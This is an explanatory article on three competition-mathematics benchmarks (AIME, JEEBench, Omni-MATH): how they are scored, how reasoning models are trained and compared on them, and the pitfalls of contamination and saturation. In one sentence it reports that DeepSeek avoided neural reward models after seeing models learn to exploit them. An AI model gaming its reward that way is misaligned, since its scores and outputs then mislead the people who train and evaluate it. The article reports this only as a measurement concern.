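# AIME, JEEBench and Omni-MATH: what three competition-mathematics benchmarks test and how to compare models with them

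## Why exam problems are used to compare reasoning models

In machine learning, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed scoring method, so anyone can run two systems on the same tasks and compare the results. AIME, JEEBench and Omni-MATH are benchmarks made of exam and contest problems originally written for human candidates. Researchers and AI companies use them to compare language models, which are programs that produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Most of the interest is now in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of working before they answer.

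### What a reasoning model does differently

Writing out their working helped language models even before reasoning models existed. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tuned a model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on school word problems. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out the steps first, and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. But a model that made an early mistake kept building on it, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that such solutions soon became unrecoverable. The working was also short, and a year later Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, limited Google's mathematics model Minerva to 512 tokens per problem.

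The change came with o1, which OpenAI described in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. OpenAI says this taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one failed.

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a recipe of this kind four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took an ordinary language model and a stock of questions with known answers. For each question the model produced 16 attempts. A simple program gave each attempt a reward $r_i$ for a correct final answer (plus one for keeping to the required layout), and the training then compared each attempt with the others on the same question:

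$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and that each attempt is scored only on its final answer, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Subtracting the mean score (0.25) and dividing by the standard deviation (about 0.43) gives each right attempt a value of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes text like the right attempts more probable and text like the wrong ones less probable.

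The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, nonetheless began to write increasingly long reasoning, in which it checked its work, reconsidered steps and changed methods. DeepSeek limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for most of the training and 65,536 after that, 64 and 128 times Minerva's limit. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

### Why mathematics with short answers

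This kind of training needs a reward that a program can calculate without judgement. Contest mathematics provides one because the model can put its final answer in a box for the program to compare with the reference answer. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use a second neural network to mark reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such markers over a long training run.

Numerical answers also make models easier to test, because they take less human work to mark than proofs. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) describes an ongoing test of models on newly released contests. A program does nearly all of the marking for the numerical contests, but for the proof contests, experts first write a grading scheme and then two of them mark every solution by hand.

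Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) argued in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that contest problems test problem-solving in a fairly strict sense. The solver has to analyse the question, choose a promising method from many and chain the steps together, rather than just apply a known procedure as in a routine exercise. Contests also provide human results for comparison, though these need care, as the o1 announcement shows (below).

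The drawback is that the features that make a problem convenient for testing also make it convenient for training, and past contest papers are available on public websites with full solutions.

### The basic terms

Final-answer marking checks only whether a response's last answer matches the reference. If the reference is 204, a response that ends in 204 earns the point even if the argument before it is nonsense. "Matches" normally means mathematical equality. Lewkowycz and colleagues, for example, used algebra software so that $1/\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{3}/3$ would count as the same answer. Models do sometimes reach correct answers through flawed working. In *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, the paper that introduced JEEBench, Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023) read through the working of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 100 problems. It answered about 27 correctly, and 20 of those had sound working throughout.

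Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right. Testers usually estimate it by averaging several attempts per problem. A model that solves a problem in three of four attempts scores 0.75 on it, and the mean over all problems is the model's pass@1. Pass@k, with k above 1, is a much more lenient measure because a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

A majority vote takes the most common answer among several attempts as the model's answer. If five attempts give 18, 26, 18, 14 and 18, the model's answer is 18. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method and called it self-consistency. Some tables label it "cons@64" or "maj1@64", where 64 is the number of attempts. The method works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so incorrect attempts give different answers while correct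 ones agree. It fails when a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts.

The gap between a model's scores on a single attempt and on a vote over many attempts can be larger than the gap between two models. On AIME 2024, OpenAI reported 74.4% for o1 with a single attempt per problem (pass@1) and 83.3% with a vote over 64 attempts. The score rose to 93%, or 13.9 out of 15, when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts per problem. OpenAI compared this last score with the top 500 students in the United States, although students take the exam only once.

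Contamination is a model's exposure to test problems, their answers or close copies during training or tuning, which can inflate its score. OpenAI found parts of BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks, in GPT-4's training data and left that benchmark out of its results, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Balunovic and colleagues also count it as contamination when a developer picks the best of several model versions by their scores on a benchmark, because this fits the model to the benchmark even if none of the problems were in the training data.

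A model's training cut-off is the date of its most recent training data. A model with a cut-off in December 2024 cannot have trained on the AIME papers of February 2025, though its training data may include older problems that resemble them.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. If three models score 97%, 98% and 98% on a set in which one or two problems in a hundred have faulty reference answers, the ranking carries almost no information. GSM8K and MATH, which dominated this kind of testing from 2021, both became saturated.

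### How GSM8K and MATH filled up

Cobbe and colleagues commissioned human writers to produce GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems, about 1,000 of which are reserved for testing. A typical problem asks how many cookies each person gets if Beth bakes four batches of two dozen and shares them equally among 16 people; the answer is 6. Solutions take two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve every problem. MATH, from Hendrycks and colleagues, contains 12,500 problems from American school contests, 5,000 of them for testing. The problems are divided into five levels of difficulty, with AIME problems at level 5.

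GSM8K and MATH both seemed likely to stay hard for a long time. The best of the early models scored 6.9% on MATH. In an informal trial on 20 MATH problems, a student who disliked mathematics got 40% and a three-time International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist got 90%. Cobbe and colleagues projected that, if only model size changed, a model would need $10^{16}$ parameters to reach 80% on GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as the largest model they used. Under the same assumption, Hendrycks and colleagues projected that a model would need $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40% on MATH.

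In June 2022, Minerva, with 540 billion parameters, passed the second mark and almost reached the first. Comparisons published by Lewkowycz and colleagues show where the gain on MATH came from. PaLM, the general model of the same size that they started from, scored 8.8%. Further training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers raised the score to 33.6%, and a majority vote over 64 attempts raised it to 50.3%. On GSM8K, Minerva reached 78.5% with majority voting. Hendrycks and colleagues had written that solving MATH would take new methods, not bigger models, so the projection was less wrong than it looks now, although the methods arrived sooner than expected.

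GPT-4 scored 92.0% on GSM8K in March 2023, against 57.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* discloses in a footnote that OpenAI had included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's training data. This weakens the comparison because GPT-4 had trained on the same style of question, although the test problems are different. MATH remained difficult for longer. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model before o1, scored 60.3%, and o1 scored 94.8% in September 2024. In its o1 announcement, OpenAI said that GSM8K and MATH no longer distinguished frontier models from one another, and it reported AIME results instead.

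Other researchers had already been building harder sets. When Arora and colleagues gave GPT-4 samples of 50 questions in 2023, it solved roughly 60% of those from MATH but only about 20% of the mathematics questions from JEEBench. In *Omni-MATH*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) graded their problems on a ten-level scale and judged that GSM8K corresponded to the first level and MATH to the second. The best model they tested on the full range, o1-mini, scored 60.54%.

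### The three sets at a glance

| Set | Source | Problems | Subjects | Answer format | Years covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong US school students | 30 a year | Mathematics | Whole number | New papers every year; a score should name its year, as in "AIME 2024" |
| JEEBench | JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes | 515 | Mathematics (236), physics (123), chemistry (156) | Multiple choice with one or several correct options, whole number, or decimal | 2016 to 2023 |
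| Omni-MATH | Olympiads and other contests, national and international | 4,428 | Mathematics | Free-form: a number, an expression or another short answer | Past contests, none later than 2024 |

### What a tester has to decide

Anyone who runs a comparison on these sets makes five decisions, and the order matters because each one limits the next.

1. Which set to use. It has to suit the strength of the models, since a set on which they all score near zero separates them no better than a saturated one. GPT-4o got 9.3% on AIME 2024; GPT-5 got 95.0% on AIME 2025. The subject matters too, because a total score on JEEBench is more than half physics and chemistry.

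2. Which settings to run. These include the number of attempts, the use of a vote, the limit on length and any access to tools such as a calculator. To save money, Gao and colleagues capped o1-mini at 4,096 tokens per problem, so their 60.54% describes o1-mini under that cap and probably understates what the model could do. Published figures can be loose on this point even within one document. OpenAI's announcement of o1 puts GPT-4o's average on AIME 2024 at 12% in the text and at 9.3% in the appendix.

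3. How to mark. Whole numbers need only a simple comparison. Free-form answers need algebra software or a model judge, meaning a second language model that decides whether an answer matches the reference, and either of these makes mistakes of its own.

4. How to check for contamination. The easy case is an exam held after the model's training cut-off. For anything older, which includes all of JEEBench and Omni-MATH for a current model, the tester has to look for indirect signs.

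5. How to read the result. One problem is worth 3.3 percentage points on a year's AIME and about 0.02 on Omni-MATH, so a lead of three points may amount to a single problem on the first and well over a hundred on the second.

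## AIME: fifteen problems with whole-number answers

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is the middle stage of a three-stage contest for school students. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) has run it since 1983. The exam is meant to sort a few thousand strong teenagers quickly and without arguments over marks, and most of the features that make it convenient for testing language models follow from that purpose.

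### Who takes the exam and under what rules

Students qualify for the AIME through the AMC 10 or the AMC 12, which are 75-minute multiple-choice papers with 25 questions each. The AMC 12 covers the full high-school curriculum apart from calculus, according to MAA's *American Mathematics Competitions*. For the 2026 exam, MAA set the qualifying marks so that at least one in 40 students who took the AMC 10, and one in 20 who took the AMC 12, would be invited. Random Math's *2025–26 AIME Qualifying Thresholds Released* lists qualifying marks between 96 and 105 out of 150, depending on the paper.

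The AIME is a three-hour exam with 15 questions, which get harder from 1 to 15. Every answer is an integer from 000 to 999. The instructions, reproduced in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems*, allow scratch paper, rulers and compasses but no calculators or computers. A student's score is the number of correct answers, with no partial credit and no penalty for wrong ones.

The ban on computers matters more for a model than for a student. A model that can run code is taking a different and much easier exam. For example, the last question on the 2025 AIME I is about triples of whole numbers, each no larger than 729. A short program can check all of the roughly 387 million such triples.

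From 2000 to 2026, the AIME normally had two papers a year, with different questions. AIME I is the main one, and AIME II is for students who cannot make the first date. In 2026 they were held on February 5 and February 11, according to MAA's *2025-26 AIME Thresholds Are Now Available*. MAA disqualifies anyone who takes both, so a human AIME score is always out of 15.

The top scorers go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) or its junior version, each of which consists of six proof problems spread over two days and nine hours. For the 2026 USAMO, MAA ranked candidates by an index:

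$$\text{USAMO index} = \text{AMC 12 score} + 20 \times \text{AIME score}$$

The AMC 12 could add at most 150 points to this total and the AIME 300, so each AIME question was worth as much as 20 points on the AMC 12. According to MAA's *2026 USAMO and USAJMO Invitations Determined* (2026), about 11% of entrants, or roughly 600, were invited to one of the two olympiads, which implies about 5,500 entrants.

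### What the answer format does for a tester

A blind guess at an AIME answer is right about once in a thousand times. Someone who guessed at all 15 questions would expect to get 0.015 of them right, compared with nearly four on a 15-question multiple-choice paper with four options per question. Guessing therefore adds almost nothing to an AIME score, so even a low score is informative. In Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a results table from a company that tests language models, the weakest models scored 0.42%, or two correct answers in 480 attempts.

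Marking checks whether two whole numbers match exactly, and the only small difficulty is the leading zero. The official form of an answer may be 070, while a test file for AIME 2025 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, stores the same answer as 70. A program that compared characters would mark a correct 070 as wrong. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), part of an open collection of AI tests, avoids this by removing the box around the answer and comparing the numbers.

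AIME gives no partial credit, which makes a score easy to compute but harder to interpret. A model that makes a mistake in the last line of a long, otherwise correct argument gets the same zero as one that made no progress. A model that reaches its token limit before giving an answer also gets zero. In May 2026, Inspect Evals corrected its marking program because an empty response of this kind made it crash instead of counting as incorrect.

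Mathematical results usually aren't whole numbers below 1,000, so the exam writers convert them. On the 2025 AIME I, ten of the 15 questions include a conversion. The table shows the main kinds with examples from the 2026 papers, using the solutions in LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2026 AIME I Solutions* and *2026 AIME II Solutions*.

| Actual result | What the student must report | Example |
|---|---|---|
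| A fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms | $m+n$ | $252/25$ becomes 277 |
| A fraction $m/n$ in lowest terms | $100m+n$ | $7/54$ becomes 754 |
| A multiple of a square root, $m\sqrt{n}$ | $m+n$ | $676\sqrt{5}$ becomes 681 |
| A count above 999 | The remainder on division by 1,000 | 26,244 becomes 244 |
| A decimal | The nearest integer | 155.7 becomes 156 |

The problem must specify the form of the result, or the conversion to a whole number would be ambiguous. For example, $2\sqrt{3}$ and $\sqrt{12}$ are the same number, but if the result is written as $a\sqrt{b}$ and the answer is $a+b$, the first form gives 5 and the second gives 13. The problem therefore also states that $b$ is not divisible by the square of any prime, which leaves only $2\sqrt{3}$.

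Converting answers to whole numbers also loses information. With $m+n$, the wrong fraction 8/53 would earn the same mark as the right one, 7/54, because both add up to 61. The less common $100m+n$ would distinguish them, giving 853 and 754. Rounding lets through even more wrong answers, since any area between 155.5 and 156.5 gets the mark. I expect lucky matches to be rare, but they are a reason to read some of the working when a result looks surprising.

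The format rules out questions that ask for a proof or a construction. In Problem 11 of the 2026 AIME I, for example, the numbers 1 to 64 go into an 8×8 grid, and the student has to make the total of the differences between neighboring cells as large as possible. A full solution would prove that no arrangement can exceed 3,896 and give an arrangement that reaches it. But students submit only the remainder when 3,896 is divided by 1,000, which is 896. A student or model that finds an arrangement that reaches 3,896 and assumes nothing beats it gets full marks. Balunovic and colleagues note more generally that models can reach correct final answers by recognizing a pattern or by brute-force enumeration.

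### An early problem and a late one

Problem 1 of the 2025 AIME I is about number bases. In base $b$, the numeral 17 means one $b$ plus seven, and 97 means nine $b$s plus seven. The task is to find every base above 9 in which 17 divides 97, and add those bases together. (The base has to be above 9 for the digit 9 to exist.)

In ordinary notation, $b+7$ must divide $9b+7$. The solution in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1* rewrites the larger number in terms of the smaller:

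$$9b+7 = 9(b+7) - 56$$

Because $b+7$ divides $9(b+7)$, it divides the whole expression exactly when it divides 56. The divisors of 56 are 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 14, 28 and 56. Since $b$ is greater than 9, $b+7$ is at least 17, so it must be 28 or 56, and $b$ is 21 or 49. Both work. In base 21 the two numbers are 28 and 196, and $196 = 7 \times 28$. In base 49 they are 56 and 448, and $448 = 8 \times 56$. The answer is $21+49=70$, which a student enters as 070.

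This problem depends on one idea, but a student who missed it could still get the answer by trying bases one at a time. Problem 15 of the 2026 AIME I is much harder. It defines a "cell loop" as the one-cell-thick border of a rectangle of grid cells at least two cells long in each direction, so a 2×2 block counts as one. Students must count the ways to divide a 10×10 grid into exactly five loops. One way is to nest the loops one inside another, and another is to lay five 2×10 strips side by side.

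The solution from LIVE by Po-Shen Loh begins by working out which arrangements are possible at all. Look at the outermost loops, meaning those that lie inside no other loop. Their rectangles tile the grid. Suppose that rectangle $i$ contains $n_i$ loops and that its shortest side of even length is $e_i$. Filling it takes at least $e_i/2$ loops, because removing an outer layer shortens that side by only 2. It covers at most $10e_i$ cells, because no side is longer than 10. Adding up over all the rectangles gives

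$$100 \le 10\sum e_i \le 20\sum n_i = 100$$

The two ends are equal, so equality holds throughout. Every outermost rectangle must therefore run the full length of the grid, so the only possibilities are the whole square or a row of parallel slabs.

The same argument applies inside each loop, and the rest is careful counting. If the outermost loop is the border of the whole grid, it leaves an 8×8 grid for the other four loops, which can be arranged in 27 ways. Otherwise the slabs have even widths that add up to 10, in any order, and the wider slabs can be filled in several ways. This gives 28 arrangements with vertical slabs and 28 with horizontal ones, for a total of $27+28+28=83$.

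Extrapolating from smaller grids gives the wrong answer here. A 4×4 grid has 3 arrangements, a 6×6 grid has 9 and an 8×8 grid has 27, so the pattern suggests 81. Whether or not the grid size was chosen for this reason, it prevents a model from getting credit for the kind of pattern-spotting that usually goes undetected when only the final answer is marked.

### How students score

The median entrant usually solves four to six of the 15 questions (27% to 40%), according to Vals AI. Entrants have already qualified through the AMC. The median was 6 on both papers in 2025 and again in 2026.

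Full marks used to be very rare. On the 2010 AIME I, according to the MAA, 3 of 3,618 students scored 15 and 316 scored zero. The average was 4.1, and a score of 13 put a student in roughly the top 1%. More recently, the average rose from about 4.3 in 2023 to about 6.4 in 2026. The scores alone cannot show whether the papers became easier or the entrants better prepared, so it is safest to compare a model's score with human scores from the same year.

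For AIME 2025, Balunovic and colleagues report a score of 84.4% for the top 1% of human entrants, or about 12.7 questions out of 15. Ten of the twelve models in the same table scored higher. The comparison is useful but rough, because the conditions differ. Each student had three hours and one attempt at one paper, while each model's score is an average over four attempts at both papers. The top 1% were also selected by their scores on this same exam, so their figure includes some students who did better than they usually would.

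### From the o1 launch to the 2026 papers

AIME became a prominent benchmark in September 2024, when OpenAI launched o1, and DeepSeek soon used it for R1-Zero. It appealed to developers of reasoning models because long working made a large difference to the score. On the 60 problems that Vals AI used, GPT-4o scored 13.96% and o1 scored 71.46%. On a 15-question paper, those scores equal about two and nearly eleven correct answers, which would be weak and very strong results for a human entrant.

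GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than the length of their working, so Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended reasoning, gives a cleaner comparison. It scored 22.29% without extended reasoning, using about 1,700 tokens per problem, and 44.58% with it, using about 26,500.

The exam was also cheap to run. Balunovic and colleagues measured the average cost of running a model once through a contest of about this size, which ranged from 18 cents to about $9 across the twelve models in their table. A few of the questions come with diagrams that add nothing to the text, so Vals AI could omit the diagrams and test text-only models.

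AIME's other attraction was a new set of questions every February. AIME 2026 replaced AIME 2025, and Inspect Evals had a ready-made version by March. By then the leading models scored close to the maximum on the older papers. Vals AI last updated its AIME table in April 2026, about a year and a half after o1 made the exam well known as a benchmark, and no longer runs the test on new models.

### What "AIME" can mean in a results table

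A student's AIME score covers 15 questions, but a model's may cover 15, 30 or 60, and the column heading often doesn't say which.

| Tester | Label | Problems | Attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for o1 | AIME 2024 | Score given out of 15 | 1, 64 or 1,000 |
| Balunovic and colleagues | AIME | 30, from 2025 | 4 |
| Vals AI | AIME | 60, from 2024 and 2025 | 8 |
| Inspect Evals | AIME 2026 | 30, from 2026 | 1, judging by the standard error |

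A score out of 15 can mean that the tester used one paper, or that the tester used both and averaged the scores. Anyone who tested a model between February 5 and February 11, 2026 had only AIME I, so a score from that week covers half of the problems later called "AIME 2026".

An advantage of a 60-problem test is that each question changes the score by only 1.7 percentage points, instead of 6.7 on a single paper. But the test combines the 2024 and 2025 exams, and Vals AI warns that performance can vary significantly between the two years. A model that scored 95% on the 2024 problems and 75% on the 2025 problems would have the same 85% overall score as a model that scored 85% on both.

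The choice can change which model comes out ahead. Balunovic and colleagues report 91.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, both with reasoning switched on. Vals AI reports the opposite order, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 88.19% and DeepSeek V3.2 at 84.58%. Both columns are headed "AIME". The difference in years may explain part of the reversal, but so may the settings, the exact model versions and chance.

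Scores can be hard to compare even when the year is given. On AIME 2026, Inspect Evals reported 76.67% for OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano and only 40% for its successor, GPT-5.4 nano. On the older problems, Vals AI had the successor ahead, by 88.75% to 81.18%. The command that Inspect Evals published specifies the model but not how much it should reason, so default settings are a more likely cause of the lower score than a loss of ability. A useful label would be something like "AIME 2025 I and II, pass@1 over four attempts, no tools", along with the reasoning setting.

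In 2027, MAA will move the AIME to commercial testing centers to protect its integrity and hold one exam in a two-day window in February, with no AIME II. Unless MAA writes different questions for the two days, the count will change again, and "AIME 2027" will mean 15 new problems, half the usual number. Students will answer eight questions in the first 90 minutes and seven in the next 90. According to *What is the AIME?* (Cheng, 2026), a guide from a test-preparation company, the two parts will be comparable in difficulty, so testers who have used a question's position on the paper as a rough measure of its difficulty will need another measure.

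## JEEBench: problems from India's engineering entrance exam

JEEBench consists of 515 questions from the Joint Entrance Examination (Advanced), or JEE Advanced, which is used to select students for the Indian Institutes of Technology. A JEEBench score needs more explanation than an AIME score because the set includes physics and chemistry, more than half of the questions are multiple choice, and some answers earn partial credit.

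### How the exam works

Indian students reach JEE Advanced through JEE Main, a national exam with far more entrants. According to JEE (Advanced)'s *Information Brochure* for 2026, about the top 250,000 JEE Main candidates may take the advanced exam, and nobody may take it more than twice. The advanced exam has two compulsory three-hour papers on the same day, each with sections on physics, chemistry and mathematics. Candidates work at a computer, can switch between English and Hindi, and may not bring a calculator.

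The exam is very hard to score well on. JEE (Advanced) (2026) reported in June that 179,694 candidates had taken both papers and that the top score was 330 out of 360. The brochure had set the minimum for the main rank list at 35% of the total marks and 10% in each subject. The organizers lowered it to about 25.6% and 7.3%, so candidates needed 92 marks, with at least 8 in each subject.

Wrong answers can also lose marks. In recent exam papers, a multiple-choice question with one right option typically gives 3 marks for the right answer and deducts 1 for a wrong one. If several options are right, choosing all of them earns 4 marks and choosing any wrong option loses 2. A blank scores zero in both cases, so candidates have to decide which questions to leave blank.

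The exam is useful for testing models partly because tens of thousands of candidates have a strong personal reason to find mistakes in its answer key. The organizers publish a provisional key, give candidates more than a day to object, and take the objections into account in the final key.

### What removing the diagrams did

Arora and colleagues took the 2016 to 2023 exam papers from the exam's official website, converted the questions to text and checked the results by hand. They excluded every question with a diagram, about 40% of the total. That left 236 questions in mathematics, 123 in physics and 156 in chemistry.

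The exam gives the three subjects equal weight, so removing questions with images left JEEBench with a different balance. If its 515 questions are about 60% of the original set, each subject started with roughly 285, and JEEBench kept about 83% of the mathematics, 55% of the chemistry and 43% of the physics. Physics lost the most because questions about circuits, lenses and pulleys usually include a drawing, while questions about integrals rarely do.

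An overall JEEBench score is not a mathematics score. If $M$, $P$ and $C$ are a model's scores in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the overall score is

$$\frac{236M + 123P + 156C}{515} \approx 0.46M + 0.24P + 0.30C$$

Suppose one model scores 0.60 in mathematics and 0.90 in the two sciences, and another scores 0.80 in mathematics and 0.73 in the sciences. Both get 0.76 overall, although they are 20 points apart in mathematics. A comparison of mathematical ability should therefore use only the 236 mathematics questions.

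### Four kinds of answer

Each question has one of four answer types, each with its own marking rule. The last column of the table gives the average score for a random guess.

| Type | Questions | Marking rule | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-correct | 110 | 1 for the right option out of four | 0.25 |
| Multi-correct | 186 | 1 for exactly the right set of options; otherwise 0.25 per right option, or 0 if any chosen option is wrong | 0.10 with two right options, 0.22 with three |
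| Integer | 82 | 1 for the right whole number | 0.10 if the answer must be a single digit, otherwise close to 0 |
| Numeric | 137 | 1 for a number within 0.01 of the reference | Close to 0 |

The multi-correct rule follows the exam's partial credit, which gives one mark out of four for each right option. If the reference answer is ABD and a model answers BD, it scores 0.5 for two right options and no wrong ones. If it answers BCD, it scores 0 because C is wrong.

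Each random score for this type is an average over all possible answers. Four options allow 15 answers, excluding a blank. If the right answer is AB, then AB earns 1, A alone and B alone earn 0.25 each, and the other 12 earn nothing. The average is $1.5/15 = 0.10$. In the exam, each of those 12 answers would lose 2 marks, and a random guess would lose 1.2 marks on average.

Guessing scores about 0.1 on JEEBench as a whole, so a score near 0.1, unlike a similar score on AIME, is no evidence of ability. Because JEEBench gives partial credit, a model that scores 0.40 hasn't necessarily solved 40% of the questions.

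The numeric rule can reject answers that the exam would accept. *mmJEE-Eval* (Mukherjee and Ghosh, 2025), which describes a later benchmark built from the same exam, reports that the official key often accepts a range of values. If the key accepts anything from 2.30 to 2.40 and JEEBench stores 2.35, a model that rounds early and answers 2.31 would get full marks in the exam but zero on JEEBench. A tester who sees many near misses on numeric questions should check them against the official key.

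### A calculus question that GPT-4 got wrong

One of the integer questions asks how many values of $x$ between 0 and 1, inclusive, satisfy

$$\int_0^x \frac{t^2}{1+t^4}\,dt = 2x - 1$$

Nobody has to evaluate the integral or find $x$. It is enough to study the difference between the two sides:

$$f(x) = \int_0^x \frac{t^2}{1+t^4}\,dt - 2x + 1$$

At $x=0$ the integral is zero, so $f(0)=1$. The expression inside the integral is never more than $\tfrac12$, because $1+t^4$ is always at least $2t^2$. The integral from 0 to 1 is therefore at most $\tfrac12$, so $f(1)$ is at most $\tfrac12 - 2 + 1 = -\tfrac12$. Since $f$ is continuous and changes from positive to negative, it equals zero at least once between 0 and 1.

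To rule out a second solution, look at the slope:

$$f'(x) = \frac{x^2}{1+x^4} - 2 \le \tfrac12 - 2 = -\tfrac32$$

The slope is always negative, so $f$ falls all the way from 0 to 1 and can cross zero only once. The answer is 1. (The crossing is at about $x=0.523$.)

GPT-4 differentiated both sides of the original equation instead. That gives

$$\frac{x^2}{1+x^4} = 2$$

which has no real solution, since the left side never exceeds $\tfrac12$. But this is a different question. It asks where the two sides have the same slope, and two curves can cross at a point where their slopes differ. The same mistake on the equation $x=1$ would give $1=0$ and suggest that it has no solution either.

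GPT-4's derivative is correct, so a calculator would not have helped here. The guessing figures above also don't fully apply to a question like this one. The plausible answers to a "how many" question are mostly 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a model is much more likely to guess right than if the answer could be any number.

### GPT-4's results in 2023

Arora and colleagues found that the open models they tested scored close to random guessing. GPT-3.5 scored 0.177 and GPT-4 scored 0.309. The researchers then tried to raise GPT-4's score by asking it to work step by step and by taking a majority vote over eight attempts.

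| How GPT-4 answered | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.212 | 0.352 | 0.423 | 0.309 |
| Step by step | 0.280 | 0.335 | 0.468 | 0.350 |
| Step by step, majority vote over 8 | 0.308 | 0.449 | 0.463 | 0.389 |

Mathematics was GPT-4's weakest subject in every row. With the vote, its overall score of 0.389 was eight points higher than its mathematics score, so using the overall score to measure its mathematics would overrate it by about a quarter. The vote raised the physics score most and didn't improve the chemistry score. My guess is that chemistry questions depend more on recalling facts, and a model that has a fact wrong tends to have it wrong in every attempt, but the scores alone don't establish this.

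Arora and colleagues also had GPT-4 criticize its own solutions and revise them. Its overall score went down slightly, from 0.350 to 0.339.

In the 100 GPT-4 solutions that they read through, they found three main kinds of error:

- In 34 solutions, GPT-4 failed to recall the concept or fact that the question needed.
- In 30, it made a mistake in algebra or arithmetic.
- In 15, it had the right concept but turned it into the wrong equation. Arora and colleagues call this a grounding error. A solver who knows that momentum is conserved in a collision but leaves one of the objects out of the equation has made an error of this kind.

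A tool that calculated perfectly would have fixed at most the 30 algebra and arithmetic mistakes. These counts describe one model in 2023, and today's reasoning models may fail in different proportions.

### When wrong answers cost marks

JEEBench's ordinary score has no penalty for a wrong answer, so Arora and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they marked GPT-4 by the exam's rules, which do deduct marks for wrong answers. GPT-4 got 308 marks when the prompt didn't mention the penalties and 198 when the prompt included the marking rules.

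Knowing the rules helps a candidate only if they can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. Arora and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not judge this risk from a prompt alone. A candidate with 308 marks who blanked out 36% of the answers at random would also end up with about 198 on average.

The JEEBench researchers used a confidence threshold, rather than the model's own judgment, to decide whether to answer each multiple-choice question. They collected eight responses per question and measured confidence in an option by the share of responses that included it. The final answer contained only the options whose share reached the threshold. If none did, they left the question blank.

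Suppose the eight responses to a multi-correct question are AB, ABD, BD, BD, B, ABD, BD and BD. Option B appears in all eight, D in six and A in three. With a threshold of 0.75, the final answer is BD. This earns 2 marks out of 4 if the right answer is ABD, and leaving out A avoids a penalty if A is wrong.

The best threshold depends on the penalty. On a single-correct question, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $3p - (1-p)$ marks on average, which is positive whenever $p$ is above 25%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model with any useful information should always answer. Multi-correct questions call for more caution because selecting a wrong option loses 2 marks and any partial credit.

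Arora and colleagues used this method to project that GPT-4 would finish in roughly the top 10% to 20% of human candidates. GPT-4 scored below 0.4, which suggests that human marks on this exam are low. However, this is only a projection, and human candidates also had to answer the questions with diagrams, which GPT-4 did not.

### Scores since 2023

Small reasoning models now score almost twice as high on JEEBench as GPT-4 did. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary language model with about 7 billion parameters on 1.2 million examples of long reasoning written by a larger model, QwQ-32B. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 72.4%. In the same comparison, Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B scored 70.7%, and a small model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning examples scored 50.4%. A model with no reasoning training scored 33.9%, about the same as GPT-4 in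 2023.

The lead of 1.7 points over Nemotron-Nano-8B is too small to mean much on 515 questions. Guha and colleagues count JEEBench as a science benchmark and give only the overall score, so we can't tell how the models did on the mathematics questions. They also used JEEBench to design their training data. In more than 1,000 experiments, they compared ways of choosing questions and answers by the average score on eight benchmarks, including JEEBench. Balunovic and colleagues would count that as a form of contamination, even though Guha and colleagues removed training examples that closely resembled test questions.

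AIME 2025 played no part in those choices, so it offers a rough check. If the design process had mainly fitted OpenThinker3-7B to the eight benchmarks, I'd expect its lead over other models to shrink on a new test. It beat Nemotron-Nano-8B by 5.3 points on AIME 2025, more than its lead on JEEBench, but its lead over DeepSeek's small model fell from 22.0 points on JEEBench to 15.3 on AIME 2025. The evidence is mixed, but it doesn't suggest that most of the gain came from fitting the model to those benchmarks.

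Published JEEBench scores from 2026 are scarce. *Scientific Reasoning on JEEBench*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists only two, both from April. Qwen2.5 32B, an older open model, scored 34.38%, and a version trained with reinforcement learning on artificial problems scored 52.28%. The second score shows the effect of one training method, but it is 20 points below what a much smaller model reached in 2025, so it is a poor guide to how the best current models would perform. The OpenThoughts project has moved on to models that carry out tasks as agents, the subject of *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026).

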